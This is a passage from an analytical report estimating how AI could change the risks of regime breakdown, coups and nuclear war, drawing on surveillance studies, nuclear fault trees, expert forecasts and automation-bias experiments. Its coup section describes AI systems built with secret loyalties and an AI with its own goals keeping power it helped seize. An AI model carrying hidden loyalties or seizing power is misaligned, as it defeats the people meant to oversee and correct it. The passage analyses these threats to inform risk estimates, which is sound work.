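The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million procurement contracts of all kinds. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

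The second finding is harder to establish than the first. Officials buy cameras where they expect trouble, which can make cameras look as if they cause protest. Protest also tends to die down after a peak with or without new cameras, which can make cameras look as if they reduce it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but has nothing to do with the police. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than elsewhere.

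The effect may grow over time. MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and the government's purchases help the country's AI industry innovate. That innovation presumably gives the government better tools.

Fewer protests may not mean a lower risk of collapse. People who are afraid to protest may be just as angry as before, and neither the government nor a forecaster can see how many of them would join a revolt once it began. East Germany had one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history, yet its communist government fell within months of the first mass protests in 1989. Frequent small protests may help an autocracy by showing its leaders which local officials people hate. AI might therefore make unrest rarer but more sudden.

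In theory, surveillance could still greatly lower the risk of breakdown. In the Task Force model, a partial autocracy's odds of breakdown are 6.4 times those of a full autocracy. If that odds ratio reflects a causal effect, a partial autocracy with a 4% annual risk that became a full autocracy by using AI to crush its remaining opposition would lower its risk to about 0.65%.

A government that doesn't fear its citizens has less reason to correct its mistakes, and some of the worst disasters in history happened under governments that stayed firmly in power. By most estimates, the famine in China from 1959 to 1961 killed at least 15 million people, which is above the threshold for a catastrophe, and the Communist Party ruled throughout. If AI made such a regime permanent, the result could be an existential catastrophe even without a breakdown. Few people would consider the regime's stability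 a benefit of AI, but an analyst who counted only civil wars and coups would record it as one.

In a democracy, the same cameras could instead raise the measured risk of breakdown. An elected leader could use them to watch journalists, judges and opposition politicians, and then remove the limits on his own power. This would count as an adverse regime change if he did it quickly, but the data might never record a breakdown if he moved more slowly.

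### Coups with fewer people

A coup usually requires many people to cooperate. Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out decisions, and these people can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could do these jobs instead, allowing a small group or one person to seize power without that cooperation. They mean AI systems that are better than the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, and Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

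AI might help one person or a small group seize power in three ways. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who helps build the systems could give them secret loyalties, which would be hard to detect before an army or ministry began to rely on the systems. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves, so that nobody else had the means to resist.

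An invented example shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it and keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.9^20, or 12%. If AI does the work of 15 of them, the plot needs only five officers, and the chance rises to 0.9^5, or 59%. More people would probably also attempt a plot if the odds were better.

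Officers don't decide independently. Each tries to guess what the others will do, and a coup often succeeds because everyone comes to believe it already has. That makes the real chance of success with 20 officers higher than 12% in some plots and close to zero in others. It also means AI could help plotters without replacing anyone, for instance by faking a convincing broadcast of the president resigning.

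One objection to this argument is that armies still consist mostly of people, and software that can help plan the capture of a parliament building can't physically hold it. The objection is stronger when the person seizing power is a company executive than when it is a head of state, who already commands soldiers and may only need to reduce the number who can refuse orders.

Governments can also use AI to protect themselves. Searching officers' messages and movements for signs of a plot could make ordinary military coups rarer. A well-designed AI system might also be harder to recruit into a plot than a human officer, since bribes and threats against family wouldn't work on it. Developers could train systems to refuse illegal orders and let several independent bodies check them for hidden loyalties. Whether AI makes coups easier therefore depends heavily on who controls the systems and who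 can inspect them.

A plotter would also have to trust the AI. By removing the people who could stop him, he would also remove those who could stop the AI, and an AI with its own goals might keep the power it had seized. Such a case could easily appear twice in an estimate of total risk, once as a coup and once as direct misalignment.

Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so no experiment or dataset measures this mechanism. Records of past coups give little guidance because most come from poorer countries with weak institutions rather than the countries with the most advanced AI. Forecasters have to rely almost entirely on judgement about future capabilities and safeguards.

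### How the direction varies with the regime

Comparing the mechanisms across different kinds of government gives mixed results. The directions below are judgements based on the evidence and arguments above, not measurements.

| Mechanism | Established democracy | Partial democracy | Full autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Slightly higher risk, as elections can absorb much of the anger | Higher risk, above all where politics is already factional | Higher risk if the ruler's support rests on rising incomes |
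| Persuasion and false content | Little change so far | Higher risk around disputed elections | Lower risk if the government controls the chatbots, higher if its enemies do |
| Surveillance | Higher risk of a slide into autocracy | Either direction | Lower risk of revolt, possibly with more sudden collapses |
| Coups | Higher risk, from a very low starting point | Higher risk if a leader controls the systems | Lower risk of an officers' coup, higher risk from whoever runs the AI |

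The mechanisms can also affect one another. A government that faces protests over lost jobs has a reason to buy surveillance tools, and a leader who uses AI to replace soldiers and officials no longer needs their support. If the effects were added into one world total, a fall in breakdowns among autocracies could cancel out a rise among democracies and hide both changes.

### From a measured effect to a breakdown

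Persuasion has the best measurements, so it is the easiest place to see what a full calculation would involve. Take a partial democracy with a 2% annual risk of breakdown if its politics is not factional and 11% if it is, as the Task Force's odds ratios imply. If there is a 10% chance that its politics is factional in a given year, the overall risk is 90% × 2% + 10% × 11%, or 2.9%. The calculation then needs these assumptions:

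1. The effects that Velez and colleagues found for basic income among American voters also hold for people's willingness to compromise with opponents, in a different country.
2. Everyone in the country uses the chatbot, and it pushes all of them towards refusing compromise. In the experiment, it argued against each person's own view, so its pushes went in both directions.
3. Attitudes follow a bell curve, and the 20% of adults at one end are hard-liners who reject compromise.
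4. Each extra percentage point of hard-liners raises the chance of factional politics by one point.
5. Factionalism causes the whole difference between a 2% and an 11% risk.
6. The change in attitudes lasts all year, and no rival party, newspaper or government does anything to counter it.

The last column of the table replaces part of the sixth assumption with the finding that about 40% of a conversation's effect remains after a month.

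| | Without AI | Secret persuasion | Open conversation | Open conversation, 40% remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, in standard deviations | – | 0.034 | 0.36 | 0.144 |
| Hard-liners | 20% | 21.0% | 31.5% | 24.3% |
| Chance of factional politics | 10% | 11.0% | 21.5% | 14.3% |
| Annual risk of breakdown | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Secret persuasion adds 0.09 percentage points to a country's annual risk of breakdown. Across 40 countries in the same position, that would mean one extra breakdown about every 28 years, far too few to notice. Open conversation adds about one percentage point, or one extra breakdown every two or three years across the same 40 countries. The difference depends largely on whether people choose to argue about politics with a chatbot, which experiments that pay them to do so can't show.

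Given the sampling error in the secret persuasion experiment, the added risk could be anywhere from zero to about twice the 0.09 points. The estimate depends even more on its assumptions. If factionalism causes only half the difference in risk, the added risk also halves. Nobody has measured how many hard-liners it takes to make a country's politics factional, and the number could be very different in a country where a few of them command militias. The estimate also assumes that the chatbot persuades people away from compromise. One that argued for compromise just as effectively would lower the annual risk by about 0.09 points.

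## Estimates of the probability of nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so analysts can't estimate the risk of nuclear war by counting past cases, as they can with coups. Some analysts break the path to war into steps and estimate the probability of each step from whatever records exist. Others ask experts and skilled forecasters how likely nuclear war is.

### From a false alarm to a launch

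*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses the step-by-step approach to estimate the probability of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Such a war begins when a state wrongly concludes that it is under nuclear attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. The estimate therefore excludes deliberate attacks and accidents in which a weapon explodes without an order from leaders.

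In the American warning system, a false alarm normally has to pass through three conferences before it can start a war:

1. A satellite or radar detects what might be a missile, and operators hold a Missile Display Conference to find out what it is.
2. If a second type of sensor confirms the detection, they call a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference. The president then has to decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles can prevent a coordinated response.

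From 1977 to 1983, between 43 and 255 alarms a year reached the first conference. The second met twice in each of three of those years and not at all in the other four. No American alarm is publicly known to have reached the third. Russia had a comparable case in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket at first looked like a missile from an American submarine. Russian leaders considered a nuclear response and decided against it.

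During a crisis, an alarm needs less confirmation. Barrett and colleagues assumed that one type of sensor could then be enough if operators failed to explain the alarm before the time to decide ran out. They also assumed that the time operators need follows an exponential distribution, which gives a simple formula:

probability that an alarm is still unexplained = e^(−w/y)

Here w is the number of minutes leaders have to decide, and y is the average number of minutes operators take to explain a false alarm. For Russia in a crisis, the central figures are w = 16 for missiles launched from American soil and y = 3.5, so about 1% of alarms are still unexplained when time runs out. If the missile seems to come from a submarine near the coast, leaders have almost no time, and nearly every such alarm is still unexplained when it runs out. At the average rate for 1977–83, a country would have about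 eight first-stage alarms in a three-week crisis.

AI could change both numbers. Software that halved the time needed to explain an alarm would cut the 1% to about 0.01%, while weapons or procedures that left leaders half as much time would raise it from 1% to 10%. If AI did both, the effects would cancel out.

Barrett and colleagues combined the steps in a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to work out how often a nuclear power plant might fail. Where any one of several events is enough to cause a failure, the analyst adds their rates. Where several conditions must hold together, the analyst multiplies by the probability of each. For each type of alarm, this gives:

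mistaken launches per year = alarms per year × probability that the alarm reaches leaders × probability that leaders launch

They did this for crises and for calm periods, and added the results. They were unsure of most inputs, so they gave each one a range.

| Input | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of a US–Russian crisis | 0–6%, most likely 2% | One Cuban Missile Crisis in about 50 years |
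| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Average time to explain a first-stage alarm | 1–6 minutes | Earlier studies of warning systems |
| Probability that leaders launch in a calm period | 0–100%, averaging 33% | The 1995 rocket |
| Probability that leaders launch in a crisis | 0–100%, averaging 50% | No cases |

They then drew values at random from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated the annual risk each time.

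| Assumption | Median annual risk | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in a crisis or a calm period | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02–7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001–5% |

The first interval is extremely wide. It implies a 0.4% to 78% chance of inadvertent war over 21 years.

The probability that leaders launch is one of the inputs that contribute most to this width, and it has the least evidence behind it. Barrett and colleagues had no crisis cases to learn from, so they treated every probability from zero to 100% as equally likely. This is a standard way to represent ignorance, but it means leaders who receive a serious false alarm in a crisis launch half the time on average. Assuming an average of 5% instead would cut the average risk from crises to a tenth of their estimate.

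The other inputs have problems too. The American air defence command stopped publishing its false alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so the figures were about 30 years old in 2013. Barrett and colleagues also assumed that the Russian system works like the American one. They checked their result against history, but 37 years without an inadvertent war only rules out an average risk above about 8% a year.

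The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the median annual risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%, or to 0.3% if both did. Leaders would have more time to recognise a false alarm, even though the submarines would carry the same missiles.

### What experts and superforecasters expect

In 2024, Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The researchers asked how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys. A separate group of 401 members of the public completed a shorter version.

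| Group | Median forecast | Range of the middle half | Median as an annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.50% |

The experts disagreed so much that the choice between median and average matters. Their median forecast was 5%, but a quarter of them gave at least 18.5%, so their average must be above 6%. Participants with high forecasts cited new military technology, the decline of arms control and conflicts involving nuclear powers. Those with low forecasts cited the success of deterrence since 1945, and some doubted that a nuclear war would kill 10 million people unless the attackers targeted major cities.

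Participants could account for whatever they expected AI to do by 2045, so none of these figures is a baseline without AI. In September 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a much higher probability, 22%, for a third world war before 2050, but such a war could kill 10 million people without nuclear weapons, and the estimate came from different people.

The survey also covered the kind of mistake that Barrett and colleagues modelled. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance that some country would inadvertently detonate a nuclear weapon before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%. Those are annual risks of about 0.23% and just under 0.02%. The fault tree's median of 0.9% a year is about four times the experts' figure and 50 times the superforecasters', even though it covers only two countries. The fault tree's assumption that leaders might well launch probably explains much of the gap.

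Participants then said how their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045 would change if they knew a given event would happen before 2030. The table gives the median probability of each event and the median multiplier for the risk of catastrophe. "Fighting" means more than 500 deaths in one year.

| Event before 2030 | Probability, experts | Multiplier, experts | Probability, superforecasters | Multiplier, superforecasters |
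|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO country | 10% | 3.0 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1.0 |
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1% | 4.0 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% | 3.0 | 0.1% | 3.0 |
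| Accidental detonation | 1% | 1.0 | 0.05% | 1.0 |

The multiplier for an inadvertent detonation is surprisingly low. Tripling a 5% forecast gives 15%, which leaves an 85% chance of avoiding a catastrophe even after a country has fired nuclear weapons by mistake. That could be reasonable, since a mistaken launch might involve a single weapon and the other side might hold back. But the experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their multipliers running from 1.3 to 18.5. If the typical multiplier is right, not every mistaken launch would lead to a catastrophe, so the fault tree's 0.9% overstates the risk of catastrophe even if everything else in the tree is correct.

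The multipliers also understate how much likely events matter, because they compare the risk if an event happens with the overall risk, which already allows for the event. A relative risk instead compares the risk with and without the event. The experts' medians imply an 11.5% risk of catastrophe if China invades Taiwan. For the overall risk to be 5%, the risk without an invasion has to be about 2.8%, so the relative risk is about four, while the multiplier is 2.3. This estimate is rough because it mixes medians from different groups of experts. And since these are conditional forecasts, some of the difference in risk may reflect the hostile world in which China would invade rather than the invasion itself.

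### What the survey implies about AI

One of the policies tested in the second survey dealt directly with AI. Under it, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would jointly develop a framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that detect attacks, inform leaders and transmit orders. They would also agree to a moratorium on high-risk AI models in those systems.

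| Policy | Relative risk, experts | Relative risk, superforecasters | Probability of adoption, experts | Probability of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI framework and moratorium | 0.80 | 0.93 | 20% | 9% |
| Crisis communications network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 0.80 | 0.90 | 15% | 7% |
| All six policies in the survey | 0.50 | 0.58 | – | – |

The communications network would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk securely during a crisis. In a failsafe review, each state would look for ways its own systems could cause a mistaken or accidental launch. Supporters of the network cited the Cuban Missile Crisis, while sceptics noted that governments have sometimes left existing hotlines unused and might use a new one to spread misinformation.

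These estimates are closer to causal effects than the multipliers for events are. Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what a policy would do, not what its adoption would reveal about relations between states. A relative risk of 0.80 therefore means the policy would remove 20% of the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and 0.93 means it would remove 7%. In absolute terms, the median reduction was 0.5 percentage points among experts and 0.04 points among superforecasters.

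The 20% and 7% figures estimate the effect of the policy, which differs from the effect of removing AI, so they shouldn't be read as AI's attributable fraction. The policy would leave AI in conventional weapons, cyber operations and public debate, and it wouldn't bind India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. These limits bias the figures downward as estimates of AI's total effect. There could also be an upward bias, because some of the benefit could come from the talks, which might help governments understand each other's systems even if AI posed no danger.

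None of the participants whose answers Williams and colleagues analysed thought the AI moratorium would increase the risk, though 22% of the experts and 14% of the superforecasters expected it to have no effect. Some participants (8% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters) thought that ending the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch would increase the risk, but none thought so of the other four policies. A moratorium could in principle do harm by blocking software that explains false alarms faster, but participants may have assumed from the phrase "high-risk" that it would remove only dangerous systems.

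The policies also seem to overlap. Multiplying the experts' medians for the six policies gives a relative risk of 0.35, but their median for the whole package was 0.50. Policies could overlap if, for example, a failsafe review found the same faulty AI system that the moratorium would have banned. Adopting both would then help little more than adopting one.

Participants also considered a world in which, by 2030, most of an expert panel agreed that better detection had made Chinese, Russian or American missile submarines significantly less reliable for a second strike. The median participant's forecast didn't change. This is only weak evidence against the view that AI would greatly increase the risk of nuclear war by finding submarines, because a median can hide a large effect that a minority expects. If 40% of participants thought the risk would double and 60% thought it would stay the same,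 the median multiplier would be 1.0, but the average would be 1.4. In the actual forecasts, participants who expected a change disagreed about its direction.

### Forecasting AI in nuclear command systems

The value of a moratorium depends on how much AI governments would otherwise put into NC3. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) studied this for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*. They asked a team of Metaculus's most accurate forecasters whether the United States or China would make a neural network an essential part of certain NC3 functions by January 2028. The functions included selecting targets, planning missile trajectories and removing noise from signals. A neural network counted even if an older system checked its output, but wargaming didn't count.

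The median forecasts were 20% for the United States and 15% for China. These look low, but the answer would be yes only if credible public reports confirmed the system by 2038. One forecaster's reasoning shows how much that condition matters:

| | Neural network in NC3 by 2028 | Public confirmation by 2038 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| China | 70% | 15% | 10.5% |

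This forecaster thought both countries would probably adopt neural networks. The team generally considered China more likely to do so, because it has made AI a strategic priority and has fewer old systems to replace, but gave China the lower final figure because it is more secretive. Someone who read the 20% and 15% as probabilities of adoption would therefore underestimate both and get their order wrong.

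The forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how people saw the problem in 2022 than of the chance of adoption today. They also group together uses that could have opposite effects on the risk of war. A network that cleans up a radar signal might reduce false alarms, while one that chooses targets could shorten the time leaders have to think. Analysts need separate forecasts for these uses.

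### Why forecasts of escalation differ so much

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that examined nuclear crises one step at a time. In 2024, 36 people, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters, took part in workshops on North Korea, Russia and China. In each workshop, participants considered four hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths.

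Participants estimated the probability that a crisis would pass each of five thresholds: another 100 deaths, an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, the adversary's use of nuclear weapons in the region, the United States' use of nuclear weapons, and a nuclear attack on an American state. They could also estimate the probability that the crisis would skip thresholds, for instance going straight from an alert to an attack on an American state.

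In one of the scenarios involving China, participants' estimates of the probability of an attack on an American state differed by 20 orders of magnitude. One participant's answers implied such an attack in about one of every 11 crises. Another's implied that if the crisis happened once a second, an observer would typically wait more than 2,000 times the age of the universe to see an attack. The answers varied so much that the researchers couldn't tell whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were the most dangerous.

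Part of this range comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. If each step has a 10% probability, the chance that all five happen is one in 100,000, and if each has a 1% probability, it is one in 10 billion. Two people who disagree by a factor of ten about each step therefore disagree by a factor of 100,000 about the result. If AI made each step 20% more likely, for example by raising its probability from 10% to 12%, an attack would be about 2.5 times as likely, although the effect on any one step might be too small to notice.

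Participants were also more confident about the route to disaster than they admitted in discussion. Their estimates implied that if a crisis ended in an attack on an American state, there was a 70–75% chance that it would follow the route they thought most likely of the 16 possible. But for every scenario, participants between them chose at least five different routes as the most likely.

Participants in the Carnegie study agreed more about what would happen after the first use of a nuclear weapon. In about two-thirds of cases, they thought a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use and least likely to reach an American state. This fits the low multiplier for an inadvertent detonation in the survey by Williams and colleagues. But "use" in the Carnegie study included a test or demonstration outside the adversary's own territory, which might kill nobody. The participants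 therefore weren't necessarily optimistic about controlling a war after a nuclear attack on a city or an army.

Participants also expected nuclear forces to go on alert early. Their answers implied a 40–45% chance that fewer than 100 additional people would have died by the time the adversary raised its alert level. The Carnegie Endowment therefore suggests that preventing early alerts may be a neglected way to reduce risk. In the invented border war, both armies also move their missiles soon after the first soldiers die.

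### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters of elections or conflict deaths soon learn whether they were right. A forecast of nuclear catastrophe is much harder to check, even after its deadline. Suppose someone gives even odds that the experts' 5% or the superforecasters' 1% is the true probability. If 2045 arrives without a catastrophe, the odds barely change:

probability that 1% was right = 99% / (99% + 95%) = 51%

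Older surveys have the same problem. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 security experts how likely a nuclear attack was somewhere in the world within ten years, and their median forecast was 20%. No attack came, but this is only slight evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, because a correct forecast of 20% would still have left an 80% chance of no attack.

Governments also act on conditional forecasts, which nobody can check if the condition is never met. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie Endowment cites, American intelligence agencies estimated in autumn 2022 a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Biden administration reportedly responded with a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against it. The Russians then withdrew from the city before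 they were encircled.

Superforecasters have earned some trust, but mainly on questions whose answers were known within six months. Their record may show that they think carefully about probabilities, but not that they understand nuclear command systems. The experts know more about those systems, but people who think nuclear war is likely may be more drawn to studying it. The experts surveyed came mostly from universities and think tanks, and few were from Russia, China or the Korean Peninsula. The survey was only in English.

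Williams and colleagues also tried to measure accuracy by asking participants to predict the median expert's answers. On some questions, this method has produced forecasts as accurate as those from people rewarded for accuracy, although someone can correctly predict what colleagues believe and still share their mistakes. The third of experts who best predicted the group's forecast of catastrophe had a median forecast of 2%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 25% for the worst third. That seems to favour the lower forecasts, but experts who were better at predicting the group's answers about events before 2030 generally gave higher forecasts of catastrophe.

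Relative judgements may be more reliable than absolute ones. In the Carnegie study, participants disagreed enormously about the probability of an attack on an American state, but the workshops largely agreed on which steps toward one would be most useful to make less likely. Some of that agreement comes from the arithmetic, because most routes to an attack pass through the last few steps. An analyst could take a relative risk for AI from one group of forecasters and apply it to several baselines. But experts and superforecasters disagreed about the AI policy even in relative terms, with one group expecting it to remove nearly three times as large a share of the risk as the other.

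Some of the forecasts can be checked by 2030. If China invades Taiwan before then, the experts, who gave the invasion a 25% chance, will score slightly better on that question than the superforecasters, who gave it 19%. The multipliers will remain much harder to check, because an invasion that led to a nuclear war would be only one case, and an invasion that didn't could still have come close to causing one.

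## How AI could change communication and decisions in a crisis

In the fault tree for inadvertent war, the risk depends on how quickly operators explain a false alarm and on what leaders do if nobody can explain it. AI could affect both, as well as what leaders hear from intelligence agencies, advisers, the public and the rival government. In the invented border war, the warning software worked correctly and a leader still fired first. In a real crisis, the software might be wrong, or it might stop a leader from making a mistake.

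### Early warning and nuclear command systems

AI could make false alarms rarer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Software could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect when a faulty sensor has caused a strange reading. Technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms, so this could help a lot.

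But software can easily be wrong about things it has no examples of, and militaries have recorded many missile launches but never a nuclear missile attack. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a threat takes an understanding of the political and military situation, which AI may lack. Russian radar crews correctly detected the Norwegian rocket in 1995, but they didn't know why it was there because Norway's advance notice of the launch never reached them. A system that searched diplomatic messages as well as radar data might have found the notice, while one that only recognised rockets more accurately would have made the alarm more convincing.

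Governments keep most details of NC3 secret, and public accounts differ on how fast AI is entering it. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is focusing on planning, intelligence, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattacks. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into conventional forces and nuclear command.

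These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the same satellites, radars and analysts often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, for example, plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to identify threats that analysts might miss. Such a system could influence a nuclear decision even if nobody calls it a nuclear system.

In November 2024, China agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now said something similar. These promises cover the decision to use the weapons, but not the information behind it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that human control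 may mean little if leaders rely on AI's assessments, or if AI has left them too little time to do otherwise.

### Intelligence reports and targets

Analysts turn raw sensor data into reports for leaders. AI can help by processing far more material than they can, and it might flag a contradiction between a new photograph and an old file. It can also produce a false statement that sounds as confident as a true one, or leave out uncertainties in its sources when it summarises them.

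In spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a false intelligence report that someone had produced with help from AI nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China, both nuclear powers. The report circulated across the US military and said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The military planned to intercept the ship, and officials discovered the error shortly before the operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

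This is the clearest public case of an AI error reaching the people who plan operations against a nuclear-armed rival. But stopping a ship is far less serious than a war, and people caught the mistake. Similar mistakes happen without AI. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly concluded that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks until an inspection found nothing. Estimating AI's effect would require knowing whether such errors are becoming more common and whether staff are catching fewer of them.

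AI also sped up the choice of targets in the same war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American Maven system, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Before 2026, a team of 20 using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds on average, although separate teams could have checked different targets at the same time.

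On February 28, 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Agahi puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI without checking the intelligence behind it. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its Maven software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

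AI's part in the strike is therefore unknown. If an old file listed the school as a military building, officers could have made the same mistake with paper maps. But AI would still have contributed if officers skipped a check because of the faster pace it allowed. In a war between nuclear powers, a similar error could lead one side to fire a missile at a nuclear command post it had mistaken for an ordinary headquarters.

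### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject automated advice they should trust. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

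Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, which they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

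In the easier rounds, cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the AI had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging evidence that training helps, although the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, when fewer people had used AI.

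The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that this was far more common than following wrong advice. The figure probably overstates distrust of the AI, because it seems to include trials in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so 45% of all trials would otherwise mean that participants rejected correct advice nine times out of ten.

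Identifying aircraft in pictures is also much easier than judging a nuclear warning, and the cadets were students, not senior officers. The experiment couldn't test what happens when a system fails to warn of a real attack, which might lead operators to miss it.

More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently highly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The net effect could still be good. If new software removes nine out of ten false alarms but officers become three times as likely to believe each one that remains, the number they believe falls by 70%. That number would rise only if they became more than ten times as likely to believe each one.

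### Overloaded leaders and the options they see

Accurate information may not be enough to prevent a disaster. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) argues that existing AI could lead to nuclear war even if it never recommends a strike and people remain formally in charge.

The argument begins with psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims, so that a million deaths can seem like just a number. Because attention is also limited, people in a crisis can focus on an immediate goal, such as saving troops, and overlook larger consequences that are harder to imagine, such as famine after a nuclear war. AI then adds warnings, images and reports faster than anyone can absorb them. In one example, which is much like the start of the border war, AI correctly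 detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for something worse.

Slovic and Lin support the first part of the argument with an experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes in full. Participants imagined a ground war against Iran that the United States could win. They could continue the war, or end it sooner and with no further deaths among American troops by destroying a large city with a nuclear weapon. Each participant first saw one of two versions of the strike, and later reconsidered the choice with both versions side by side.

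| Nuclear options offered | Support for a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| A strike that kills 100,000 civilians | 31.6% |
| A strike that kills 2 million civilians | 27.6% |
| Both strikes | 40%, including 5.1% for the deadlier one |

When people saw one strike at a time, support was only four percentage points lower for a strike that would kill twenty times as many people. When they saw both, almost no one supported the deadlier strike, but the other looked moderate by comparison, so more people chose some kind of nuclear attack.

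The last row matters most for AI, because it suggests that whoever writes the list of options can change the decision. The Arms Control Association warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure lists of options that leave out more creative solutions. Software could also improve the list, for example by suggesting a reversible step that exhausted staff had missed, or by showing the expected deaths from every option and including the option of not attacking.

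The experiment is good evidence that people can make terrible choices with accurate information, but it doesn't measure what AI adds. Nobody in it used AI, and the participants were ordinary adults rather than leaders with advisers. Slovic and Lin infer that large amounts of AI-generated information would make numbing and narrow attention worse. That seems plausible, but an AI tool that cut 500 reports to the five that mattered could reduce both.

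### False content and messages between rivals

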